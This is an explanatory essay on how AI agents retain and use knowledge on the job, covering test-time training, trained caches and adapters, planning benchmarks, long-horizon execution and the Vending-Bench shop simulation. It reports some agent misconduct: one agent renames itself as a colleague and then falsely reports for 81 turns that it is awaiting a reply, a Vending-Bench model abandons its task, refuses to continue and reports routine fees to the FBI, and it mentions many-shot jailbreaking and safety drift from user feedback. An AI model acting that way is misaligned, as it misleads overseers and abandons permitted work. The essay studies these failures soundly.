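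Bajaj argues that short tests understate learning, because Luna's history cut its queries by 69% over the first 40 questions and by 83% over the last 40. Most of that increase came about because the later questions took more queries in new chats, 5.6 per question instead of 4.0. With the history, Luna's count fell only from 1.2 to just under 1, and it had been close to one query per question since the second question. Luna learned where the data is kept in a few minutes, and after that it could cut few further queries.

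Accuracy is a better measure of the kind of improvement Patel describes. Luna's history raised its accuracy by about five percentage points throughout. Terra's history raised its accuracy by 10 points over the first 134 questions and by 25 over the last 40, of which it answered 19 correctly with its history and 9 without it. Terra's growing gain resembles that of an employee who keeps getting better, but the result comes from one run on one database and needs repeating before anybody relies on it.

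*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) comes closer to testing whole jobs. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles, and each task consists of five assignments that build on one another. An agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. It can keep notes and skills throughout, but its weights don't change. Even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. Across 17 systems, the second attempt added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

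An agent that fails the first assignment automatically loses the other four, which lowers these scores. If it passed every assignment it reached with a probability of 0.75, it would complete all five in 0.75⁵ = 24% of tasks and pass 46% of the assignments overall, almost exactly what Opus 5 did. Its results are therefore consistent with an agent that is equally good at the first assignment and the fifth. Opus 5 may still have been learning, if the later assignments were harder. Comparing one attempt with two can't settle this, because both agents keep their notes. Testing it would require an agent that reached the fifth assignment with no memory of the first four.

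## Turning a long context into weights

Patel thinks what a model learns on the job must eventually end up in its weights. Several research groups have built ways to do this with a long text. In test-time training, the model updates some of its weights on the input while it is in use. In theory, any prompt already acts like a temporary weight change, but test-time training actually changes the weights, and the change remains after the text has left the context window. Related methods compress the text into a small trained cache, or change only how the model searches the text.

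### Reading as training

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a transformer in which each token can attend only to the 8,000 tokens before it. To keep something from earlier text, the model trains on the text as it reads. After every chunk of 1,000 tokens, it compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next and takes one step of gradient descent. If W(i) stands for the weights after chunk i and s for the step size, the update is:

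W(i) = W(i−1) − s × (average gradient of the loss on chunk i)

This is the inner loop, and its loss is the same −log p as in ordinary training. The text already contains each correct next token, so nobody has to label anything. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to 128 updates. Suppose the first page of the bank's rulebook explains that cash machines count as branch equipment. Training on that page makes the model slightly more likely to predict "branch equipment" after a mention of a cash machine, and this tendency can remain after the page has left the window.

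Only the feedforward networks in the last quarter of the layers change. Each of those layers also has a second feedforward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training. The number of layers that change limits how much the model can store. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep pace with full attention on longer texts. Six layers were enough, and twelve did about as well.

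Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for this. It produces weights that predict well as they stand, and a few steps of gradient descent on a new text may not improve them much. Tandon and colleagues therefore added an outer loop, which runs before anybody uses the model. It treats each training text as if a user had supplied it. The model reads the text in chunks and updates as it goes, and the training program records the loss on each chunk before the model has trained on it. The program then adjusts the starting weights, W(0), to lower the average:

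L(W(0)) = average over all chunks i of the loss on chunk i with weights W(i−1)

Every W(i−1) depends on W(0) through the earlier updates, so training has to compute how a change in the starting weights would alter each later update, which requires gradients of gradients. In a small experiment, the researchers removed attention so the model could see only the current token. The inner loop alone barely helped this model, but the two loops together brought its performance close to that of a model with full attention.

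### Good predictions, poor recall

The largest model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. At every length up to 128,000 tokens, it had a lower loss on books than a comparable model with full attention. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two designs that also keep a fixed-size memory, performed worse relative to full attention as the texts got longer.

The model's reading time per token doesn't grow with the length of the context. It read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention, and NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026), by two of the researchers, reports that it was 35 times as fast at 2 million. The tests of quality stop at 128,000 tokens, so the 2-million-token result covers only speed.

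The lower loss is weaker evidence of memory than it looks, because most of the advantage came from the early part of each text and was present even in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had made any updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest that their model does better early on because its weights have to suit only the next chunk, whereas an ordinary model's weights have to suit everything it may read later. By the end of a long text, the two models had nearly the same loss, which is still a good result for a model that can attend to only the last 8,000 of 128,000 tokens.

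It did far worse at recalling exact details. In one needle-in-a-haystack test, the models had to find a number hidden in a long text. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| 8,000-token window with test-time training | 99 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| 8,000-token window without it | 100 | 43 | 28 | 16 | 5 |
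| Share of the text inside the window | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 |

Beyond 8,000 tokens, the model scored the same with test-time training as without it, and both scores are close to the share of the text that the window covers. So the model could apparently find the number only while it was still inside the window. Remembering a random number doesn't help to predict the rest of a text, and one small update is unlikely to store it in the weights. A bank could expect such a model to pick up the vocabulary and general content of its policies, but not to recall an account number from fifty pages earlier.

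Training is also slow. At 8,000 tokens, the context length at which most training usually happens, it took 3.4 times as long as with full attention, partly because the fastest attention software doesn't support gradients of gradients. Starting from an existing model would avoid much of this extra training time. Later work, including *Select-TTT* (2026), adds test-time updates to pretrained models such as Qwen3-4B.

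Weight updates may preserve a skill better than they preserve a specific number. Samuel Knoche's essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment with Hope, a Google design in which some layers update often and others rarely. The models had to learn Manchu and Kalamang one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, learning the second language largely wiped out the first. With layers updating at three different rates, the models did nearly as well as when they had learned only one language.

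### A trained cache for one document

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a short KV cache, called a cartridge, to stand in for the cache of a whole document, and leave the model's weights unchanged. The cartridge for a 100,000-token document might have 2,048 positions. It starts as the keys and values of the document's first 2,048 tokens, and gradient descent then changes them until they no longer correspond to particular words.

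When the researchers trained a cartridge only to predict the document, it memorised the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model then did badly on other kinds of question. They therefore give the model an excerpt of 512 to 4,096 tokens and have it generate a question and answer about it. Training then adjusts the cartridge until the model's predictions without the excerpt are close to its predictions with the excerpt, a technique called context distillation.

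Across the tests, cartridges matched the full text with 38.6 times less memory and let a chip produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. One test used the Kalamang grammar, whose source file is 484,000 tokens long, too long for the 128,000-token window of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. With a cartridge made from the whole book, the model translated into English 11 chrF points better than with the first 130,000 tokens in its prompt. But it scored the same with a hand-picked selection of 60,000 tokens, which fits Aycock and colleagues' finding that most of the book adds little.

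Making a cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, or four chip-hours. Suppose that answering the bank's questions from the full text would take T chip-hours, and that the speed-up held. The cartridge would then pay for itself when:

T × (1 − 1/26.4) > 4

This is about 4.2 chip-hours of questions, which a busy bank would soon reach. However, the speed-up applies when many users each have their own document. If all the bank's staff ask about the same rulebook, they can share one ordinary cache, so the saving would be smaller. The bank would also have to retrain the cartridge whenever a rule changed.

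Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried storing documents in LoRA weights. On Kalamang, a cartridge scored 4.5 points higher than a LoRA of the same size. Larger LoRAs damaged the model's general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA grew. With a large cartridge, it fell only to 54.3%.

### Updating only the queries

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, keep the full text in the cache and change how the model searches it. They blame many failures on long inputs on what they call score dilution. The attention proportions add up to one, so the relevant token competes with every other token in the text. If its score is higher than those of m distractors by a margin of Δ, its share of the attention is:

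1 / (1 + m × e^(−Δ))

With a margin of 5, the relevant token gets 60% of the attention among 100 distractors but only 1.5% among 10,000. To keep 60%, it would need a margin of 9.6. They argue that writing out more reasoning doesn't reliably help, because the model generates the extra tokens with the same diluted attention.

The method reads the text once and stores the KV cache. It then repeats three steps 32 times: it picks a random passage of 128 tokens, measures how well the model predicts it, and adjusts only the weights that compute queries. The keys and values don't change, so the cache remains valid. Updating all the weights would invalidate it, and for a text of 100,000 tokens, even one update would take as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens.

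The 32 small updates take about as much computation as 8,192 tokens of reasoning, so the researchers compared the two. These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B on two suites of long-document tasks:

| Suite | Direct answer | With reasoning | With query updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| ZeroScrolls | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |

The headline gains of 12.6 and 14.1 points are relative to direct answers, and they shrink to 6.1 and 8.6 points relative to reasoning. Bansal and colleagues also chose the step size separately for each dataset, which probably favours their method a little.

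The benefit of query updates depends on the length of the context. In one test, the model had to find a faulty entry in a log of bank transfers. In logs of about 500 tokens, reasoning got 36% correct and query updates got 28%. In logs of 9,560 tokens, reasoning fell to 1% and query updates to 8.4%, so the updates helped, but the model still usually failed. Results on summaries were mixed, since finding one passage is rarely the main difficulty in summarising.

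The researchers prove that an update can sharpen attention if it rewards attention to the right passage. The actual method trains on random passages without identifying which one matters, so their measurements are better evidence than the proof. In the longest transfer logs, the faulty entry received 25% of the attention with query updates and 4% with reasoning.

### Writing the weights faster

Training on raw text can teach a model the wording without the meaning. *LIFT* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about the University of Notre Dame, which mentions in brackets that a religious order has its headquarters in Rome. A model fine-tuned on the passage placed the headquarters on the campus, while one fine-tuned on questions and answers about the passage correctly answered Rome.

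*LIFT* has a larger model write up to ten questions and answers about every sentence of a document, then fine-tunes a LoRA on them. On questions that draw on a whole document, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 15.4% to 27.3%. The 15.4% was measured with the document cut to fit an 8,000-token window, so the result doesn't compare fine-tuning with reading the full text. Fine-tuning on the raw text instead reached 25.2%. Questions about single sentences teach the model little about how distant parts of a document fit together.

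*Doc-to-LoRA*, by Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI (2026), trains a second network to read a document and write LoRA weights for it in less than a second, so the model doesn't have to be trained on each document. On a test with short passages, the adapted model scored about 83% as high without the passage as with it in view. On a test with long documents, it scored about 86% as high.

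In a needle test, the same approach also let a model with an 8,000-token window recall a hidden number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. This shows that weights can store an exact number when the training rewards it. The second network had trained on exactly this task, though, so the result doesn't show that the approach would keep every detail of a rulebook.

*Internalizer* (2026) extended the idea to a much larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The method handles documents of up to 4,096 tokens. The adapted model correctly predicted 84.9% of a document's tokens, about 22 points more than without the adapter, but it still got about one token in seven wrong.

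### What each method keeps and when it pays

| Method | What it keeps | Work for each new text | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the window | Keys and values of every token | One reading | Memory grows with length |
| Test-time training (Tandon and colleagues) | Changed weights and the last 8,000 tokens | One reading, with updates | Loses exact details |
| Cartridge (Eyuboglu and colleagues) | A short trained cache | About 30 minutes on eight chips | Slow to revise |
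| Query updates (Bansal and colleagues) | The full cache and changed query weights | One reading and 32 small updates | Saves no memory |
| Fine-tuning on questions (Mao and colleagues) | LoRA weights | Under 10 seconds for 8,000 tokens | Weak on links between distant parts |
| Generated LoRA (Charakorn and colleagues) | LoRA weights | Under a second | Answers less accurate than with the text |

For a few questions about a contract, the bank should put the contract in the prompt. A cartridge makes sense for a stable document that people will ask thousands of questions about. Test-time training suits a stream of text too long for any cache, such as an agent's log of its own work, if a separate file preserves the exact figures. Query updates are worth trying when the right passage is in the context window but the model keeps missing it.

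All these methods need access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed model can use them only if the provider offers them. Providers save money by running many customers' requests through the same weights at once, which makes separate weights for each customer awkward. Knoche therefore expects the methods to be used first where many people share one set of updates, or where a company would pay for a model updated with its code and procedures.

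### Inspecting, deleting and retesting

Suppose the bank finds that its assistant is applying an old overdraft rule. If the rule is in the prompt, an employee can find the sentence and delete it, but a rule learned through weight updates isn't stored as a sentence that someone can delete. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that nobody knows how to remove such a pattern from the weights reliably.

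Weight updates can also make safety test results out of date. Developers normally test a model with fixed weights and then release that same model. If it keeps learning from its users after release, the results describe an earlier version. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, raises the same problem for alignment methods that assume a single unchanging model.

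The Oxford essay gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant learns from what satisfies its users, it will gradually refuse less, even if nobody is attacking it. The essay proposes limits on how far a model may drift before someone retests it, logs of what it has learned, and separate fixed components for safety behaviour. Tandon and colleagues already keep some feedforward networks fixed, but to protect general knowledge, and their models had no safety training to preserve.

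However, a model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) found that enough examples in a prompt could override safety training. A long window can also hold months of notes and corrections that no tester has seen. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from June 2026, points out that testers can't easily imitate such a history, because each entry depends on what the agent did earlier. Text files are also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on whatever it had picked up.

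The essay still favours text, because people or monitoring software can read what an agent has retained and remove it to restore the tested model. This is a real advantage, but people can read a prompt without being able to predict its effect. An employee could check all 2,000 of the bank's labelled messages without noticing that they teach the model to treat one group of customers with more suspicion.

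A cartridge or a LoRA falls in between. It is a separate file, so the bank can delete it and return to the original model. The bank can't cut one sentence out of the file, but if it has kept the document, it can correct the text and make a new file. *Doc-to-LoRA* does this last step in less than a second, and *vSFT* (2026) lists being able to store and edit adapters as ordinary text among its method's main advantages. The bank can also question the adapted model without the document to find out what it learned. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reads adapters this way, but notes that how faithful the answers are depends on the network that wrote the adapter.

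Updates from many sources are harder to control once they are combined. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) merges the adapters of several documents into one, because storing an adapter for every document is unsustainable as new documents keep arriving. To remove one document cleanly, the bank would have to rebuild the combined adapter from the others, which it can do only if it has kept them. If a model learns from thousands of conversations and then discards them, the bank can't rebuild it this way. If the bank wants weight updates, it should keep the source texts, start each round from the tested model and repeat the safety tests on the result. It should also run those tests with its longest prompts.

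## Planning puzzles and the execution of long plans

An agent that remembers everything about a job still has to work out what to do and in what order. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state of affairs to a goal. A planning problem has three parts:

- an initial state, which lists everything that is true at the start
- a set of actions, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and changes that it makes to the state
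- a goal, which lists what must be true at the end

The classic puzzle is Blocksworld, where a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold only one block at a time. It can't pick up a block that has another on top, or put anything on such a block. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three blocks. A starts on B, and C is beside them on the table. The goal is to have C on B and A on C.

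| Step | Action | Stacks on the table, bottom block first | In the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | B–A, C | nothing |
| 1 | Take A off B | B, C | A |
| 2 | Put A on the table | A, B, C | nothing |
| 3 | Pick up C | A, B | C |
| 4 | Stack C on B | A, B–C | nothing |
| 5 | Pick up A | B–C | A |
| 6 | Stack A on C | B–C–A | nothing |

The hand could move A straight onto C, which would achieve half the goal in two actions. But it would then have to take A off again before it could move C. Planning is hard because actions can interfere with each other in this way, and because there are many possible arrangements. Three blocks have 13, five have 501 and ten have almost 59 million.

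A bank faces the same kind of problem when it moves a customer to a new account. It has to open the new account before it moves the direct debits, and move the direct debits before it closes the old account.

Making a plan, carrying it out and revising it are separate abilities, and each needs different things in working memory. To make a plan, a model needs the rules, the goal, the state each possible action would lead to, and the options it has already ruled out. To carry out the plan, it needs the plan, the current state and its place in the plan, but it can forget the rejected options. Revising takes the most memory. For example, if a gas company rejects a customer's new account number, the agent needs to know what it expected to happen, what happened instead, which later steps depended on the expected result, and why it chose this plan over the others.

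### Worked plans in the prompt

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues found that many-shot prompting helped Gemini 1.5 Pro with logistics planning problems, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages.

Bohnet and colleagues tested several models on a wider range of puzzles. The models had to write the whole plan at once, without checking moves. With one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% of Blocksworld puzzles with three to seven blocks. With 40 examples it solved 48%, and beyond that it stopped improving or got worse. GPT-4 Turbo started near zero and needed 200 examples to reach 43%. On a task that required finding a way through rooms, Gemini reached 77% with 400 examples.

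They also fine-tuned a much smaller Gemini model on plans from an ordinary planning program. In this table, the scores are percentages, and all the prompt examples and training data came from the easier problems.

| Test problems | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | Smaller Gemini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 46.3 (70 examples) | 96.3 |
| Blocksworld, 8–9 blocks | 36.3 (70 examples) | 81.6 |
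| Logistics, 1–2 packages | 56.4 (30 examples) | 99.8 |
| Logistics, 3–5 packages | 11.3 (30 examples) | 10.8 |

Bohnet and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning consistently beats prompting, but fine-tuning used far more data, with 25,500 training puzzles for Blocksworld. Its advantage also disappeared on delivery problems with more packages. The fine-tuned model solved 99.8% of problems with one or two packages but 10.8% of those with three to five, so it probably had not learned a general method for delivering packages.

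### Retrieving plans or constructing them

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, would expect such a collapse. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), he argues that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they piece together text that resembles their training data without searching for a plan that works. In his view, fine-tuning only gives the model more plans to retrieve.

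Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, also point out that a model spends the same time computing its next token however hard the question is, whereas a real search takes longer on harder problems. They think many researchers mistake knowledge about planning for planning. A model's outline for a wedding can seem sensible because nobody checks whether one step makes a later one impossible.

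Kambhampati proposed testing for retrieval by changing the names in a puzzle. If "stack" and "block" become unrelated words, the puzzle is logically the same, and an ordinary planning program solves it just as easily, but a model that relies on familiar text should fail. His group had built a benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), in which planning software generates the problems and checks the answers. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) used 600 of its puzzles with three to five blocks. None of the prompts for these scores included a worked example.

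| Model or program | Ordinary names | Changed names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward (planning program) | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows fit Kambhampati's account very well. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the puzzles even when the prompt explained which old name each new name stood for.

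By contrast, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, still solved 37.3% of the puzzles when the researchers replaced the names with random strings, which could not have been in its training data. But on 110 larger puzzles that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. When the goal was impossible, it identified it as impossible 27% of the time and wrote out a full plan anyway 54% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that such models are closer to reasoning than to retrieval, though their answers are not guaranteed to be right.

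Reasoning also weakens the argument about computation, because although the time per token is fixed, the model can write more tokens for a harder problem and keep its intermediate work in the context window. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a Blocksworld puzzle with changed names.

### Competition problems with hundreds of blocks

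Results from newer models contradict the strong form of Kambhampati's claim. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. The study also repeated every problem with random strings in place of names. It now includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The table gives the number of problems solved.

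| Model or program | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (standard planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

In four of the eight domains, Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random strings, which might have let it draw on its training. In the other four, it solved nearly as many problems with random strings (134) as with ordinary names (141), which retrieval of remembered plans can't plausibly explain.

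The planning programs still have advantages. They usually finish within seconds on a single processor core, while the models need racks of GPUs. Gemini solved 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, against LAMA's 34. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and they expect the programs to remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table first and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block, or about 1,900 for 477 blocks. Kambhampati could fairly object that the model retrieved this strategy from its training, but it still had to apply the strategy to an arrangement it had never seen and write out hundreds of actions without losing track of a block. The strategy moves most of the difficulty from making the plan to carrying it out.

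### How far a model gets with a perfect plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. The plan is a sequence of these words. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

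A small error rate matters a great deal on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which it has an even chance of success, set this equal to one half and take logarithms:

pⁿ = 0.5

n × ln p = ln 0.5

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 gives the length at which nine runs in ten succeed.

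| Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance of success | Steps with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible plan ten times as long, even though it looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore think slowing progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks. The table also shows why a bank should want more than an even chance of finishing without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, an agent can take only about 105 steps before more than one customer in ten ends up with a mistake.

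The formula assumes that errors are independent, that p stays constant, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Real agents can violate all three assumptions, so the true value can be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

Without reasoning, the models in the test did badly. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a faultless run fell below one half within 15 turns, which by the formula means an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per step. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

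*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could keep a simple counter that only goes up by one, in a test where they wrote down the count at each step. But inserting extra blocks of text into the prompt harmed their counting far more than their work on each item. An agent with a long checklist may therefore be more likely to lose its place than to get a step wrong.

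### Learning from its own mistakes, in the wrong sense

In the running-total test, accuracy per step fell as the turns went by. Errors carried forward can't explain this, because a step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the problem was the growing length of the history or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length alone had some effect, but models with more than 200 billion weights stayed nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even for the largest models.

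The researchers call this self-conditioning, and it is probably the same process that makes many-shot prompting work. A history full of wrong totals makes more wrong totals likely, because the model treats its own past answers as examples of how to continue. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that earlier errors and length also separately lowered later accuracy in long written answers.

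When Qwen3 models reasoned before each step, they were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step didn't remove the effect of past errors, so the training seems to matter. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, whereas ordinary training rewards it for likely continuations. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the model approach each turn afresh.

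Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. If the formula applied, GPT-5 would need about 99.99% accuracy per step to achieve this. These models are all from 2025, and the test is unusually clean because every step has one right answer. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that the count is subjective.

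A longer record can therefore harm a plan as well as support it, because it preserves every wrong turn along with the goal, the reasons and the results so far. For models without reasoning, Sinha and colleagues got longer correct runs by deleting all but the most recent turns. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. It would work poorly for moving a customer's accounts, since the reason for leaving one direct debit alone might be fifty steps back. Compaction could in principle keep the reason and drop the mistakes, but Patel's experience with Claude Code shows that it can do the opposite.

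*LEAD* (2026) reports that breaking a task into separate steps, each with its own small context, is more effective than shortening the context. But if the steps are completely isolated, the model can't notice that an earlier one went wrong. LEAD therefore has the model look a few steps ahead before committing to an action, which gives it a chance to correct errors.

### Noticing that a plan has failed

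An agent that can correct its errors can complete longer plans. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fully repairs nine mistakes in ten. Its effective error rate is then 0.1%, and the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693. In this example, better checking helps as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

Models have been poor at checking their own work. Kambhampati and colleagues had GPT-4 colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour, then criticise and revise its own solutions. The self-criticism made its results worse, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them. In the running-total test, asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, since the rechecking used up the context window and introduced new errors. The survey *The Horizon Gap*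 (2026) concludes that self-correction without outside feedback is still unreliable. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at finding.

Kambhampati's solution is to have the model propose plans and a separate program check them and report errors. Valmeekam and colleagues note that this had already solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld puzzles with models that did much worse alone. The bank has checkers like this for some steps, such as a payment system that rejects invalid account numbers, but none for whether closing an account was a good idea.

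In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), all six small models tested became more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the call and its error message were in the transcript. They repeated it exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, and the error message made little difference. An agent's notes should perhaps describe a failed call without copying it.

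*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, although evidence of the mistake had appeared on its screen twice.

This was an extreme case of a common pattern. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A larger window would not have given these agents anything they lacked. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover. A human annotator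 might also have judged some runs differently.

Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan or policy, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

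## A simulated shop and a video game played over hundreds of hours

Running a small business is a good way to test whether an agent can keep doing easy things sensibly for months, because each daily job can be very easy. A business plan can't simply be marked valid or invalid, as a plan for solving a puzzle can. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

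### A vending machine and $500

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers with a search engine and orders by email. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about what they sell, and the goods arrive a few days later. A second agent plays a human helper who stocks the machine, collects the cash and changes prices on request.

The simulation calculates sales from each product's normal price, normal sales and price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above normal would cut sales by about 20%. It then adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer.

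A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the agent saw only the latest 30,000 at any time. To compensate, it could keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts and a searchable collection of texts. Its score is its final net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran most models five times, and one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours.

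| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day the window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | still selling on day 67 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
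| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Sonnet made far more than the human on average, but only three of its five runs ended with more than the initial $500, and in the worst it sold nothing. In its best run it tracked the average daily sales of each product and identified that weekends were busier, which the human missed. The comparison is weak evidence because only one person played, but that person thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played, while every model had runs that failed.

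### The delivery that came later in the day

The breakdowns usually began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to stock the machine on the morning of that date. The goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported that there was nothing to stock. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again in the evening.

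In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, it decided that the whole system had failed. It also wrongly believed that the run would end after ten days without sales, rather than ten days without paying the fee. It then declared the business closed, but the simulation went on charging $2 a day, and Sonnet reported these charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the software prompted it to continue its mission, it answered that "the business is dead" and that there was no mission to continue.

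Other models broke down differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing, and cut its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing that it was about to use a tool but never called one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business too, but hundreds of messages later it reread an old delivery email, noticed the date and started selling again. This recovery was unusual, because once a history is full of talk about collapse, a model tends to produce more of it, much as wrong totals led to more wrong totals in the tests by Sinha and colleagues.

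### Was the window too small?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits didn't cause the breakdowns. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled. If the growing input had caused the failures, they should have come while the window was still filling. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

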